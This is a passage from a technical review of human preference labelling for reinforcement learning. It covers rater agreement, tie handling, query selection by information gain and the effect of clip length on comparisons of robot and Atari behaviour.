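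The kappa values support "easier", and they rose because more people chose a side, not because more people pressed the key for a tie. The main evidence for "harder" is from walk, where the match with the synthetic labeller dropped in the last two rounds, about when the agents began to diverge. On stand and run, the match rose slightly over those rounds. Walk also ended with a gap of only 0.11 between the two kinds of agent, compared with 0.35 on stand.

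The explanation is hard to apply to the stand task. By the eighth round, raters had high agreement on most stand pairs, and ties were still becoming rarer. Yet over all of training, stand had the lowest match with the synthetic labeller, and it had the largest final gap. People who find a question hard tend to split or call a tie. These raters agreed with each other, but their choices differed from the reward, which suggests that they shared an idea of good standing that differs from the standard in the reward formula. If so, the agent did badly partly because the researchers scored it by a standard the raters weren't using.

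Something similar may have happened on the walk task. The agent that the crowd taught was running rather than walking, since both its feet left the ground at the same time.

In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared animations with each clip's return (its score on the task) printed above it to help with ambiguous pairs. In some comparisons, most of them still chose the clip with the lower return, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. The printed returns probably influenced other answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would agree with the scores without seeing them.

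In Metcalf and colleagues' study, the gap opened after the last round of questions, which suggests another possible cause. For the remaining 310,000 steps, the reward model stayed fixed while the agent kept training to raise its score, so the agent would have reached behaviour that no rater had judged. Metcalf and colleagues say that the crowd's reward models generalized less well to unseen behaviour close to the target. That could happen even if people had answered every question correctly, as long as few questions compared good behaviour with slightly better behaviour.

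This would also reconcile the two statements. Late pairs could be easier on average because many of them showed a good clip beside a bad one, while raters gave ties and split votes on the few pairs of good clips, which the synthetic labeller can still rank.

The published results can't confirm this. After the first round, the crowd and the synthetic labeller judged different clips because their agents had learned different behaviour. A proper test would have both label the same pairs of clips from later rounds, then train agents from the same starting point on each set of labels. Metcalf and colleagues report that comparison only for the first round. The ten training runs in each crowd average also used one pool of crowd answers, so the spread between runs doesn't show how much the results would change with different raters.

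### Keeping only the pairs that people agree on

If disagreement is a sign of bad labels, a researcher could discard the disputed pairs. Metcalf and colleagues tested this after the first round. They ranked the pairs by agreement and trained agents on the top 100, the bottom 100, or 100 chosen at random.

| Pairs used | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
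| Random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

As expected, the disputed pairs produced the worst agents on every task. But the agreed pairs produced clearly worse agents than a random selection of pairs on stand and walk. On run they produced slightly better agents, but the difference was within a standard deviation.

Overlap between the two sets and low agreement overall weaken the test. With only 173 usable pairs, the top 100 and bottom 100 shared 27. Only about 30 pairs reached even moderate agreement (a kappa of about 0.5), so most of the "highest agreement" set was still fairly disputed. The result also comes from nearly random behaviour at the start of training, and filtering might work differently later, when people agree more.

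Still, there are good reasons to expect a random selection to do better. One is that obvious pairs soon have little effect on the reward model. In the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer pushes the two clips' scores apart with a strength of 1 minus the probability the model already gave that answer. The strength is 0.5 when that probability is 50%, but only 0.02, or 25 times weaker, when it is 98%.

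Suppose that the walker lies on the ground in clip A, takes a stumbling step in clip B, and takes a slightly steadier step in clip C. Nearly everyone prefers B to A and C to A, but only 60% prefer C to B. A filter that drops close comparisons keeps the first two and removes the third. The reward model then learns that lying down is bad, but it has no data on which step is better, which is the information the agent needs once it is on its feet.

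The dropped answer would probably have been correct too. By the calculation above, if each person is right 60% of the time, the majority of fifty people is right about 90% of the time, so disagreement between individuals is a poor reason to distrust the majority of a large group. A single rater's label would be right only 60% of the time, but it couldn't be filtered by agreement.

Filtering can also remove useful ties. It is unclear whether it did so here, because Metcalf and colleagues describe the agreement score in two ways. If the score covers all four answers, a unanimous tie ranks at the top, but if it covers only left and right, a tie ranks at the bottom.

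Another option is to keep every pair and record the share of votes each clip received. A 60 to 40 vote would count as 0.6 for one clip and 0.4 for the other, just as a tie already counts as half for each. Metcalf and colleagues used the majority answer, so their experiment did not test how well this would work.

### Examples, instructions and filters

Researchers can also try to raise agreement before raters start answering. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Uni-RLHF* on a simulated car that has to turn left across traffic. They had hired about 100 crowd workers aged 18 to 45, none of whom had worked on reinforcement learning or robotics.

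The researchers labelled 300 clips themselves as an expert standard. Five crowdsourcing "instances" then annotated 100 clips each in three settings. In the first setting, people saw only a description of the task. The second added five worked examples in which the researchers explained their own answers, and the third added filters. Agreement with the expert labels improved at each step and reached 98%.

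To filter the labels, the team mixed in some questions that the experts had already answered and discarded labels that fell below a set accuracy. The team also checked answers during the work and rewrote the task description where people had misunderstood it.

It is hard to say how much of the 98% reflects better judgement, because removing weak raters raises the average even if nobody improves. Suppose eight raters match the experts 98% of the time and two match them 70% of the time. The average is 92%, and dropping the two raises it to 98%. Dropping them is a sensible way to clean a dataset, but the 98% then describes only the raters who were kept, on the same measure used to select them. The gain from the worked examples does not have this problem.

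The expert standard was also the researchers' own opinion, not the task's reward, though their opinion may have been the better guide in this case. Agents trained on the crowd's answers completed the left turn in 70% of attempts, compared with 52% for agents trained on a synthetic labeller's answers and 53% for agents trained on the hand-written reward, which combined eight factors. Each figure averages three training runs, and the crowd-trained agents had no such lead in the other two driving tasks.

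*RobotEQ-Video* (2026), a benchmark on whether a robot's actions are socially appropriate, used stricter filters. It gave each candidate rater 20 test samples and removed everyone whose agreement was below the group's average. That rule always removes someone unless all the scores are equal, however careful the raters are. The researchers then excluded the actions on which the remaining eight raters did not agree well enough. Agreement measured after such filtering is weak evidence of how ordinary raters would answer ordinary questions.

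### Speed and "humanness"

Agreement also depends on the question raters are asked. In *AlignDiff*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) asked people to compare clips of a walker on five attributes separately. Each clip lasted about three seconds, and raters could answer left, right or equal. The project shares several researchers with *Uni-RLHF*.

In the main collection every worker labelled different pairs, so nobody could calculate agreement. The team went back to some of the workers, and three labelled the same 100 pairs. The table shows the share of pairs on which all three gave the same answer. For speed and torso height, which the simulator can measure, it also shows how well people's answers matched the simulator's measurements.

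| Attribute | All three agree | All three agree, ties left out | Match with simulator | Match with simulator, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 84% | 99% | 85.55% | 96.96% |
| Torso height | 77% | 91% | 84.25% | 98.16% |
| Stride length | 81% | 93% | – | – |
| Left or right leg preference | 79% | 97% | – | – |
| Humanness | 72% | 86% | – | – |

Agreement among three raters is a stricter test than agreement between two. If all three agree on 72% of pairs, two raters picked at random from the three agree on 72% to 81%.

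Leaving out ties raises agreement on speed from 84% to 99%, so nearly all the disagreement was over whether a difference was large enough to mention. On humanness, people still contradicted each other on 14% of the pairs where they chose a side. With only 100 pairs and three volunteers, the ranking of the attributes is rough, and the five-point gap between humanness and torso height could be chance.

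The instructions partly explain the difference. They defined speed as how far the walker moves to the right. For humanness, raters had to judge how similar the movement was to a person's and mark down falling and shaking. These criteria left raters to decide for themselves whether, for example, a limp is more human than a shuffle.

Vaguer attributes also seem to need more labels. When Dong and colleagues cut the training data from 3,200 labels to 800, their model's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 91.8% on speed and from 87.6% to 79.3% on humanness. They put the larger drop down to how abstract humanness is. This is a problem for preference-based reinforcement learning because a simulator can already measure speed, so people are most needed for qualities like humanness, on which they agree least.

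In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) found the same disagreement when five people chose which of two robot-hand movements looked more human-like. In the two tasks for which the researchers plotted each person separately, most people leaned the same way as the group and some leaned the other way. The raters had not all seen the same pairs, so the plots do not give an agreement rate. The researchers also asked raters to choose a side only when they were certain, and about half of the answers in the evaluations were "Not Sure", which would hide many disagreements.

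### Agreement on robot videos in 2025 and 2026

Newer papers on robot evaluation report agreement more often, and their figures are generally much higher than a kappa of 0.45, but most of these figures come from easier questions.

*R2S-Eval* (2026) is the closest to an ordinary comparison study. Three annotators judged 200 pairs of videos from the simulated benchmark LIBERO and another 200 from simulations modelled on real robot tasks. They chose the better performance by smoothness, continuity, task completion and control of force. All three agreed on 78.5% of the LIBERO pairs and 80% of the others. Because there were only two possible answers, two of the three annotators still agreed on each remaining pair. Average agreement between any two annotators was therefore 86% for LIBERO and 87% for the others. Kappa would be a little over 0.7 if annotators chose the left and right videos equally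 often.

In a third of these pairs, however, one robot succeeded and the other failed. If the annotators were unanimous on all of those, they were unanimous on only 68% to 70% of the rest, where kappa falls to about 0.6. Agreement is still higher than in the walker crowd, but these three annotators had a more clearly defined task, with four written criteria and no option to call a tie.

Raters agree even more on yes-or-no questions. For *PROVE* (2026), one annotator used a fixed rubric to judge whether robots had completed their tasks, and a second annotator gave the same answer on 95.4% of 1,000 attempts. In *RoboGaze* (2026), two annotators looked for failures in 914 robot clips. Their kappa was 0.74 for whether something had gone wrong, and a similar measure was 0.58 for how serious it was. Agreement on whether something had gone wrong fell from 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds to 0.63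 for clips longer than 80 seconds.

Other papers used scores. Eight people rated 800 videos from 1 to 5 for *BOT-Scale* (2026), and the correlation for a single rater was 0.82. Ten experts used a scale of 1 to 10 for *Eval-Actions* (2026), and a single expert's reliability was 0.88. Those experts knew whether the robot had succeeded, which probably brought their scores closer together. These figures show that people put a varied set of videos in much the same order, which is easier when some robots fail outright and others finish smoothly. Raters will see far fewer obvious contrasts in a training program that picks pairs for which its reward models' predictions are uncertain.

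When nearly every episode gets the same rating, kappa can be low even if raters almost always agree, because much of that agreement would be expected by chance. In *VABench* (2026), three annotators agreed unanimously in 97.41% of episodes on a criterion that nearly every episode met, but kappa was 0.72. On another criterion, they were unanimous in 87.38% of episodes, and kappa was higher, at 0.80.

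### Different tastes or inconsistent answers?

All of these studies compare people with each other, and some of their disagreement is legitimate. In *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), participants chose which of several robot actions they considered most appropriate in a given scene. Because the benchmark is about individual preferences, it does not count differences between participants as errors. It measures the quality of the answers by whether the same participant repeats them.

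This suits questions of taste better than judgments of a left turn across traffic, but asking raters the same question twice would be useful for both. Metcalf and colleagues' platform did not let anyone judge the same pair twice, so their first-round kappa of 0.1 could reflect either different ideas of which flailing walker is closer to running or guesswork. If raters were guessing, clearer pairs or better instructions might help, but people with settled, different views would still disagree.

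A study of FARPLS, an interface for comparing robot trajectories, measured how consistent its raters were. In a session of 200 comparisons at four seconds each, showing raters 20 of the pairs a second time to check their consistency would add only 80 seconds.

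## How often do raters see no difference, and which pairs cause it?

In Dong and colleagues' study, nearly all the disagreement about speed was over whether a gap was big enough to mention. The number of ties in a study therefore depends partly on each rater's threshold, as well as on which pairs the program picks and which buttons the researchers provide.

A rater may not choose a side for any of three reasons. The clips may be equally bad, as when two pendulums have both fallen over. One clip may be better by too little to see. After 1.5 seconds, a robot running at 5.1 metres per second is only 15 centimetres ahead of one running at 5.0, and few people would notice. Or there may be nothing to judge because a pendulum has swung off the screen. An interface with a single "no preference" button records all three the same way.

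### What the 2017 instructions told raters

Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to press "tie" if "both clips look about the same to you", and "can't tell" if they "don't understand what's going on in the clip or find it hard to evaluate".

Two robots running at almost the same speed fit both descriptions, since they look about the same and are also hard to evaluate. A pair in which one robot falls forwards and the other backwards fits neither, because the clips look different and are clear, though they may be equally bad. The instructions defined a tie by appearance, but the program recorded it as a judgement that the clips were equally good. A rater who followed the instructions literally therefore had no suitable key for this pair.

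The task descriptions included rules for some doubtful pairs. In the pendulum task, an upright pendulum beat one that the rater couldn't see. In Reacher, where an arm has to keep its tip near a target, staying at a medium distance beat being near for a while and far for a while, although a reward that adds up the distances could score those two clips equally. In the Atari games, an agent that had died before the clip began counted as playing averagely, but a death during the clip was "definitely bad". These rules let raters give usable answers where they might otherwise have chosen a tie or "can't tell", but those answers reflect the researchers' preferences as well as the rater's.

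### What each answer does to the reward model

A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, so it can change the reward model a good deal. Suppose the model scores one clip 3 points above the other and gives it a 95% chance of winning. A tie then pulls the scores together with a strength of 0.45, compared with 0.95 for a vote for the lower-scoring clip. This correction is useful if the clips are equally good, but it is a mistake if the rater pressed "tie" because they couldn't follow the clips.

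Discarding "can't tell" answers leaves the reward model unchanged, which is appropriate when nobody can follow the clips. But if a rater presses "can't tell" for two equally good clips, discarding the answer wastes their time, and the program may show them a similar pair later.

A rater who sees no difference and can't decline to answer has to pick one of the clips. If they pick at random, their answers push the scores each way equally often, so over many pairs the average effect is the same as that of ties. Over a small number of pairs, the picks can be uneven. A typical result for 100 such pairs is 55 to 45, and training on that surplus will push the reward model to favor whatever the winning clips happened to have in common. Raters may also guess by habit. Placing clips on the left and right at random corrects for raters who press "left" when unsure, but not for raters who pick the livelier-looking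 clip.

One argument for forcing a choice anyway is that a tie button hides slight preferences. A rater who would call 5.0 and 5.1 metres per second a tie might still pick the faster robot 55 times out of 100 when forced to choose, and thousands of such answers would reveal that preference.

Christiano and colleagues considered ties from their synthetic labeller in Atari informative as long as they weren't too common. Ties never made up a large majority of that labeller's answers. The researchers published no count of ties or "can't tells" for their human raters.

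### How often do people call a tie?

Few studies publish the share of ties, but readers can sometimes work it out. *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations* (Shi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes HOCALT, a system that turns videos of a human hand into movements for a robot arm. Ten people compared clips of these movements with clips of a robot steered remotely by a person. The two clips appeared side by side in random order, and participants didn't know which method had produced which. They answered with a slider from −100 (strongly prefer left) to 100 (strongly prefer right), where 0 meant no preference.

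Participants preferred the HOCALT clip in 69.68% of comparisons, or 80.4% when ties are left out. If both percentages pool the answers in the same way, 86.7% of comparisons had a winner (69.68 / 80.4). About 13% were therefore ties, and the remote-controlled robot won the remaining 17%. The sample was fairly large for a study of this kind, with at least six people judging each of the 165 HOCALT clips across the 11 tasks, or at least 990 comparisons.

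It would be risky to plan a training study around this 13%. All the clips showed successful attempts, so raters never had to compare two failures, but they also never saw the obvious contrast between a success and a failure. The two clips in a pair always came from different methods, whereas in training they usually come from the same agent and may look more alike. The slider also makes ties rarer. Someone with a very slight preference could set it to 2, which counts as a win, but might have pressed "tie" if the only other choices were left and right. But there was no "can't tell" answer, so some of the zeros may have come from confused raters.

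Instructions can greatly increase how often raters decline to choose a side. In their robot-hand study, Ding and colleagues asked people to choose a side only when they were certain, and about half of the answers were "Not Sure". The movements were different too, so the instruction probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 13% and about half.

In each round, at most 27 of the 200 pairs got a majority of "can't tell" answers from Metcalf and colleagues' raters.

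*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) did not let raters declare a tie. Ten people who were not involved in the research each compared 50 pairs of clips of a simulated robot arm pressing a button, and another 50 of it opening a door. They could play, pause and stop each video separately. Because they had to pick one clip from every pair, nobody can tell how many of their 1,000 answers were guesses. If they were indifferent as often as raters in the HOCALT study, each set of 50 would contain six or seven guesses.

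Raters probably guessed less often because the clips came from four versions of the agent, saved at different points in its training, whose skill ranged from poor to expert. But two versions of the button-pressing agent had success rates of 73% and 74%, so some pairs of its clips may have been close in quality.

Taranovic and colleagues trained ten agents per method on these answers, one for each person. The table compares the results with those from 50 synthetic answers. PAWS is their training method, which they tested in two versions. Behaviour cloning copies recorded actions.

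| Training method | Source of answers | Button Press, success rate | Door Open, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS, two versions | People | 56% and 57% | 86% and 82% |
| PAWS, two versions | Synthetic labeller | 82% and 80% | 65% and 70% |
| Behaviour cloning | People | 45% | 74% |
| Behaviour cloning | Synthetic labeller | 69% | 48% |

People's answers seemed much worse than synthetic ones on the button-pressing task and much better on the door-opening task. The cause may be the particular clips rather than people's judgement, because all the training methods in the study, including behaviour cloning, shifted in the same direction. The experiment can't show how the missing tie button affected the results. Testing that would require one group of raters with the button and another judging the same pairs without it.

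### A threshold for differences that people can see

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, model a tie as a difference too small to perceive. They add an answer called "About Equal" to the Bradley-Terry formula, along with a threshold $\delta$ for the smallest difference a rater can notice. If the better clip leads by a reward gap of $g$, the three probabilities are

$$P(\text{better}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta-g}}, \qquad P(\text{worse}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta+g}}$$

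$$P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(\text{better})\,P(\text{worse})$$

The three probabilities add up to 1. With a threshold of 0 there are no ties, and the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. When the gap equals the threshold, the rater picks the better clip exactly half the time and mostly calls a tie in the other half, so the threshold isn't a sharp cut-off.

In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues set the threshold to 1. With a gap of 0.5, the rater picks the better clip with probability 1/(1 + e^0.5), or 38%, and the worse clip with probability 1/(1 + e^1.5), or 18%. The chance of a tie is the remaining 44%. With a gap of 3, it falls to 10%.

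The table applies the formula to four gaps. The last two columns show the gap that an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model would learn from many such answers, depending on how the program handles ties.

| True gap | Picks better clip | Picks worse clip | Tie | Learned gap, ties count as half | Learned gap, ties discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 18% | 44% | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 50% | 12% | 38% | 0.80 | 1.43 |
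| 2 | 73% | 5% | 22% | 1.67 | 2.74 |
| 3 | 88% | 2% | 10% | 2.61 | 3.89 |

Counting a tie as half a win for each clip makes the gaps too small, and discarding ties makes them too large. Neither error matters much, because the size of a predicted reward is arbitrary and the 2017 program rescaled it anyway. The proportions between gaps do matter, and both methods roughly preserve them. The bigger problem with discarding ties is that it loses answers, nearly half of them for the smallest gap in the table.

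If people do answer according to this formula, a tie button makes each answer more informative. Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can estimate an unknown quantity, is 15% higher per answer than with a forced choice when the clips are equally good. It is more than twice as high when the gap in quality is 3, because a rater who picks a clip when they could have called a tie shows that the gap is large.

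Bıyık and colleagues found the same advantage with 100 simulated raters. Programs learned faster with the "About Equal" answer than without it, even when they weren't given each rater's threshold. Using these answers also worked better than discarding them in three of the four tasks, and made little difference in the fourth. But the simulated raters followed the formula exactly, and the human raters had no "About Equal" button, so the study didn't test the formula on human ties.

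With a threshold of 1, the formula gives only a 46% chance of a tie when the reward gap is zero, which looks doubtful. That could be realistic for two different movements of equal merit, since people may still prefer one for their own reasons. But if both videos were the same recording, nearly everyone would press "tie". The formula depends only on reward, so it can't distinguish clips that look alike from clips that look different but have equal reward.

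### Why an unsure program picks near-identical clips

Each comparison takes rater time, so the program should avoid questions whose answers it can already predict. But if it always picks the pair whose answer is hardest to predict, it can select pairs that no person can tell apart.

Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate. It starts by treating every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. A correct answer to whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second would rule out about half of those speeds, but the person can't see the difference between the two.

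The trouble is that a 50% prediction can mean two things. The program may not know what the person likes, in which case the question is worth asking. Or it may expect anyone to hesitate, whatever they like. A popular selection rule called volume removal, which tries to rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible, doesn't separate the two. For a pair of clips, its score is

$$1 - \bar p^{\,2} - (1-\bar p)^2$$

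where $\bar p$ is the chance that the person picks the first clip, averaged over all the reward functions still in the running. The score can't exceed 0.5, and it gets there whenever $\bar p$ is 50%. Two copies of the same clip always give 50%, so no pair can score higher.

The alternative that Bıyık and colleagues propose is information gain. It starts with the program's uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the uncertainty the person would have:

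$$\text{information gain} = H(\bar p) - \overline{H(p)}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a 50:50 choice and 0 for a certain one. The second term is the average of the person's uncertainty under each candidate reward function.

Suppose a program is learning whether someone wants a car to drive fast or slowly, and it treats the two as equally likely.

| First clip and second clip | Fast driver picks first | Slow driver picks first | Volume removal score | Information gain |
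|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same drive twice | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| A fast drive and a slow drive | 98% | 2% | 0.50 | 0.86 bits |
| A safe drive and a crash | 98% | 98% | 0.04 | 0 bits |

Volume removal gives the useless first question the same score as the useful second one. Information gain gives the first question a score of zero, because the person would be as uncertain about the answer as the program's prediction is. It also gives the third question zero, because the program can already predict the answer, even though the question is very easy for the person. Information gain therefore favours pairs that are easy for the person to answer but hard for the program to predict, with no separate term for ease. It takes about as much computing as volume removal.

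In practice, volume removal doesn't always select identical clips, because the search often stops at a pair that scores higher than similar pairs but isn't the best overall. Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal works as well as it does only because of these incomplete searches. Adding the "About Equal" answer also prevents identical clips from getting the top score. Choosing pairs by information gain still led to faster learning in all four simulated tasks, with or without that answer.

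The 2017 program chose pairs of clips for which its three reward models made different predictions. It would not choose two identical clips, because all three models would give each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, but it could choose two clips that look identical to people. In the robotics tasks, the reward models used the simulator's numbers rather than the video, so their predictions could differ widely because of a difference in joint speeds that nobody would see on screen. Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and found that in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. Hard-to-see differences can't explain that result, because a synthetic labeller compared the clips in that test.

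Information gain has a related weakness because it relies on a formula to predict when a person will hesitate. If the formula overestimates what people can see, the program will still show raters pairs whose differences they cannot see.

### Did people find the questions easier?

Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules on people. Fifteen participants answered questions about two simulations: Driver, in which a car shares the road with another vehicle, and Tosser, in which a robot throws an object towards baskets. Twelve participants judged a real Fetch robot, which has a single arm on a wheeled base. Each task had 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by information gain, shown in random order without telling participants which rule had produced which. Before answering, participants ranked the task's features by importance to help them stay consistent.

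Participants had to choose one of the two movements each time. They also rated the statement "It was easy to choose between the trajectories that the robot showed me" from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), and answered a yes-or-no question about whether they could tell the options apart.

| Measure | Driver | Tosser | Fetch robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease rating | Information gain easier, p < 0.005 | Information gain easier, p < 0.005 | Information gain easier, p < 0.005 |
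| Pairs that people couldn't tell apart | Fewer with information gain, p < 0.05 | Fewer with information gain, p < 0.005 | No significant difference reported |
| Final behaviour | Information gain preferred, p < 0.05 | Information gain preferred, p < 0.05 | Not tested |

The average ease ratings appear only as bars in a chart, so the p-values are better evidence that the ratings differed than of how much they differed. The p-values may also be too low, because one person's 15 ratings tend to resemble each other and the test may have treated them as independent. Still, participants rated the information gain questions as easier on all three tasks. They also preferred the behaviour that the program learned from those questions in the two tasks where they judged the result, so the easier questions evidently didn't teach the program less.

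The yes-or-no question is useful because it lets raters report whether they could see any difference while still recording even a slight preference. With a tie button, they can report only one of these. However, a second question takes extra time, which would add up over thousands of comparisons.

The rule for selecting questions can also account for rater time directly. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, such as the time it takes to answer, and prove that the program should stop asking once no remaining question has a gain larger than its penalty. They tested this only in simulation. To follow the rule with real people, a program would need an estimate of how long each pair takes to compare. In White and colleagues' study, raters answered more slowly when Cheetah videos were similar, which suggests that a fixed penalty per question would be too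 low for the closest pairs.

### Learning from the pairs that people skip

A program can learn what people can see from the pairs they decline to judge, rather than from an assumed formula. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this for training on a fixed collection of recordings. People first compare some of the clips and may answer that two are too similar. A neural network then assigns each clip a position in an abstract space. Training moves two clips apart if people could distinguish them, and closer together if people called them too similar. When choosing new pairs, the program favours distances at which people have usually been able to choose.

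The reward model does not use the "too similar" answers, but they still help the program choose its next questions. Mu and colleagues report that human raters could distinguish the selected pairs more clearly, and that agents trained on those raters' answers did better than agents trained with existing methods. They also cite their own 2024 experiments, in which people had trouble choosing between similar clips.

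Avoiding similar pairs carries a risk, because an agent may learn things from close comparisons that it can't learn from obvious ones, as Metcalf and colleagues' filtering experiment suggested. Information gain reduces this risk by weighing the rater's difficulty against what the answer would reveal. A rule based only on how clearly people can distinguish two clips ignores what the answer would reveal. Mu and colleagues partly make up for this by choosing among the remaining pairs according to how much their reward models disagree.

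A simulation in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) shows another way in which avoiding hard questions can backfire. The program asked which of two drives a person preferred, then which feature had mattered most, such as speed or distance from other cars. Simulated people could answer "I don't know" to the second question. Allowing this answer raised the probability that the program gave to the true reward function after 40 questions from 0.012 to 0.016. But when the program also took likely "I don't know" answers into account in choosing its questions, the probability fell to 0.003. The researchers had expected an improvement, and they suspect that volume removal, their method for selecting questions, works badly with this kind of prediction. The ten people in their main experiment could also skip questions, but the published results don't include how often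 they did.

### Pairs that differ in only one way

Clips can be hard to compare because they differ too much. If one car drives faster and the other keeps a safer distance, the rater can easily see both differences and still not know which clip to prefer. Close-up video or slower playback wouldn't help. A tie here may mean that the advantages cancel out, or that the rater gave up weighing them.

In a pilot with a few people, Basu and colleagues found that choices seemed more consistent when the program also asked about features. They measured consistency with a coefficient that multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula, where a higher value means fewer mistakes for the same gap. The coefficient was 5.65 for comparisons with the follow-up question and 1.6 for ordinary comparisons. For a reward gap of 0.5, the higher coefficient would raise the chance of picking the better drive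 from 69% to 94%.

The researchers suggest that the pairs may have been easier because their program chose drives that differed in very few features, to make the follow-up question useful. The question may also have helped, since participants gave an average of 6.0 out of 7 to the statement that answering it improved their comparisons.

The higher coefficient doesn't prove that people made fewer mistakes, because the pairs with a follow-up question also differed less overall. If their reward gaps were 3.5 times smaller, a coefficient 3.5 times as high would mean the same share of correct choices. A fairer test would use pairs with equal reward gaps, some differing in one feature and others in several, and count how often people chose correctly, called a tie or said they couldn't tell.

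## What does a longer clip add, and what does it cost the rater?

A longer clip can make a close comparison easier. If a slightly faster robot is 15 centimetres ahead after 1.5 seconds, it will be 60 centimetres ahead after six. But the rater has to watch for four times as long, and could have used the extra time to judge other pairs.

The main finding about people comes from a short passage in the 2017 paper, where Christiano and colleagues reported that longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. Raters needed a while just to understand the situation in short clips, while for longer clips, rating time increased roughly linearly with clip length. The researchers tried to choose the shortest clips that fit this linear pattern and settled on 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari.

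A made-up example shows why this rule is sensible. Suppose people need three seconds to judge any clip of up to 1.5 seconds, and twice the clip's length for anything longer. Going from 0.75 to 1.5 seconds then takes no extra time and makes each answer more useful. Going from 1.5 to 3 seconds doubles the rater's time but makes each answer less than twice as useful, because longer clips help less per frame. The best length is therefore 1.5 seconds, where the rater's time starts to rise.

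Christiano and colleagues published no answer times for different clip lengths, and they don't say which lengths they tried or with how many people. Their finding is an observation from experience, so readers can't use it to estimate how much longer raters would take to judge a three-second clip.

The researchers compared single frames with clips in a controlled test on the robotics tasks, using a synthetic labeller that gave 700 answers per run. The agents that learned from single frames performed very differently from those that learned from clips. The researchers concluded that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results with single frames. They left out Atari because the reward model there takes several consecutive frames as its input.

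Single frames would probably be even worse with human raters. The synthetic labels are based on the reward at that moment, which can depend on the robot's speed, but a person looking at a still picture of a running robot can't tell how fast it is moving, or even whether it is moving forwards.

Clips of 1.7 seconds may also have been too short for the Atari game Qbert, in which a character hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks. The agent that learned from people never got past the first level, and the researchers suggest that short clips of the game can be confusing and hard to evaluate. People can give useful answers about Qbert in other conditions. Yuan and colleagues' agents trained on 2,000 crowdsourced comparisons scored about 11,300 points on average, compared with 8,200 for agents trained on synthetic answers. Their agents learned from existing recordings of a partly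 trained player, so the raters' view of the game isn't the only difference between the two results.

### Why a longer clip gives a clearer answer

As an illustration, if one clip's reward is 0.05 higher than the other's at every timestep, the total gap is 0.05 after one step, 1.25 after 25 and 2.5 after 50. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that the rater will choose the better clip 51%, 78% and 92% of the time, respectively.

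The improvement is much smaller when neither clip stays ahead. Suppose the gap is still 0.05 at each step, but the clip that is ahead changes at random. Most of the gaps cancel out, and the typical total gap grows with the square root of the number of steps. It is 0.25 after 25 steps and 0.35 after 50, so the probability that the rater chooses the clip with the higher total rises only from 56% to 59%.

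A longer clip also makes it harder to tell which part the rater liked or disliked. Suppose a robot walks well for 49 steps and stumbles on one, and the rater prefers the other clip. The rater's answer applies only to the clip's total reward, so fitting lowers the predicted reward of all 50 steps equally. In a five-step clip with one stumble, it would lower the predicted reward of only four good steps. The program can correct this later, because good walking also appears in clips that win, but correcting it takes more answers.

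A different reward model can reduce the problem. Yuan and colleagues trained both a standard model and one that learns how much weight to give each step. With crowdsourced answers, they tried three training algorithms on three groups of simulated tasks, and the weighted model had the higher average score in eight of the nine combinations. They suggest that it captures key events in a way closer to human judgement. They did not vary clip length, so the results don't show how much longer a clip could be with such a model.

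Neighbouring frames also look much alike. A single fifty-step clip may show little more than one stride, while ten five-step clips can show ten different situations. This similarity, and the fact that the rater's one judgement covers every frame in a clip, help explain why longer clips were less helpful per frame in the 2017 experiments.

### Which length gives the most information per minute?

The information gain that Bıyık and colleagues used to choose questions can also help to compare clip lengths. If the program has no idea which clip the rater will prefer, the formula simplifies to

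$$I = 1 - H(p)$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the rater picks the better clip, and $H$ is entropy, as before. An answer that is right 51% of the time carries almost no information. At 78% it carries 0.23 bits, and at 92%, 0.61 bits.

With a steady gap of 0.05 per step, going from 25 to 50 steps therefore gives 2.6 times as much information for twice as many frames. Longer clips would then be more helpful per frame, the opposite of what Christiano and colleagues observed. But with a gap of 0.2 per step, an answer already carries 0.94 bits after 25 steps, and the next 25 add only 0.06. So the 2017 raters may have found most pairs fairly clear even in short clips, or the clip that was ahead may often have changed partway through. The difficulty of assigning blame, which this calculation leaves out, would also have made longer clips less helpful per frame.

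To find the best length, the model also needs the rater's time:

$$T = a + bs$$

Here $s$ is the clip's length in seconds, $a$ is a fixed time for understanding the scene, deciding and pressing a key, and $b$ is the extra time for each second of clip. If we assume that $a$ is 2 seconds and that $b$ is 1 because raters watch both clips at once, a comparison of 1.7-second clips takes 3.7 seconds. That is within the average range of three to five seconds in 2017.

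The table shows bits of information per minute of rater time. Both the gaps and the use of the Atari rate of 15 timesteps per second are assumptions.

| Clip length | Time per answer (assumed) | Steady gap of 0.05 (assumed) | Steady gap of 0.2 (assumed) | Gap of 0.2, lead changes at random (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 2.1 s | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 s | 3 s | 1.9 | 14.5 | 1.8 |
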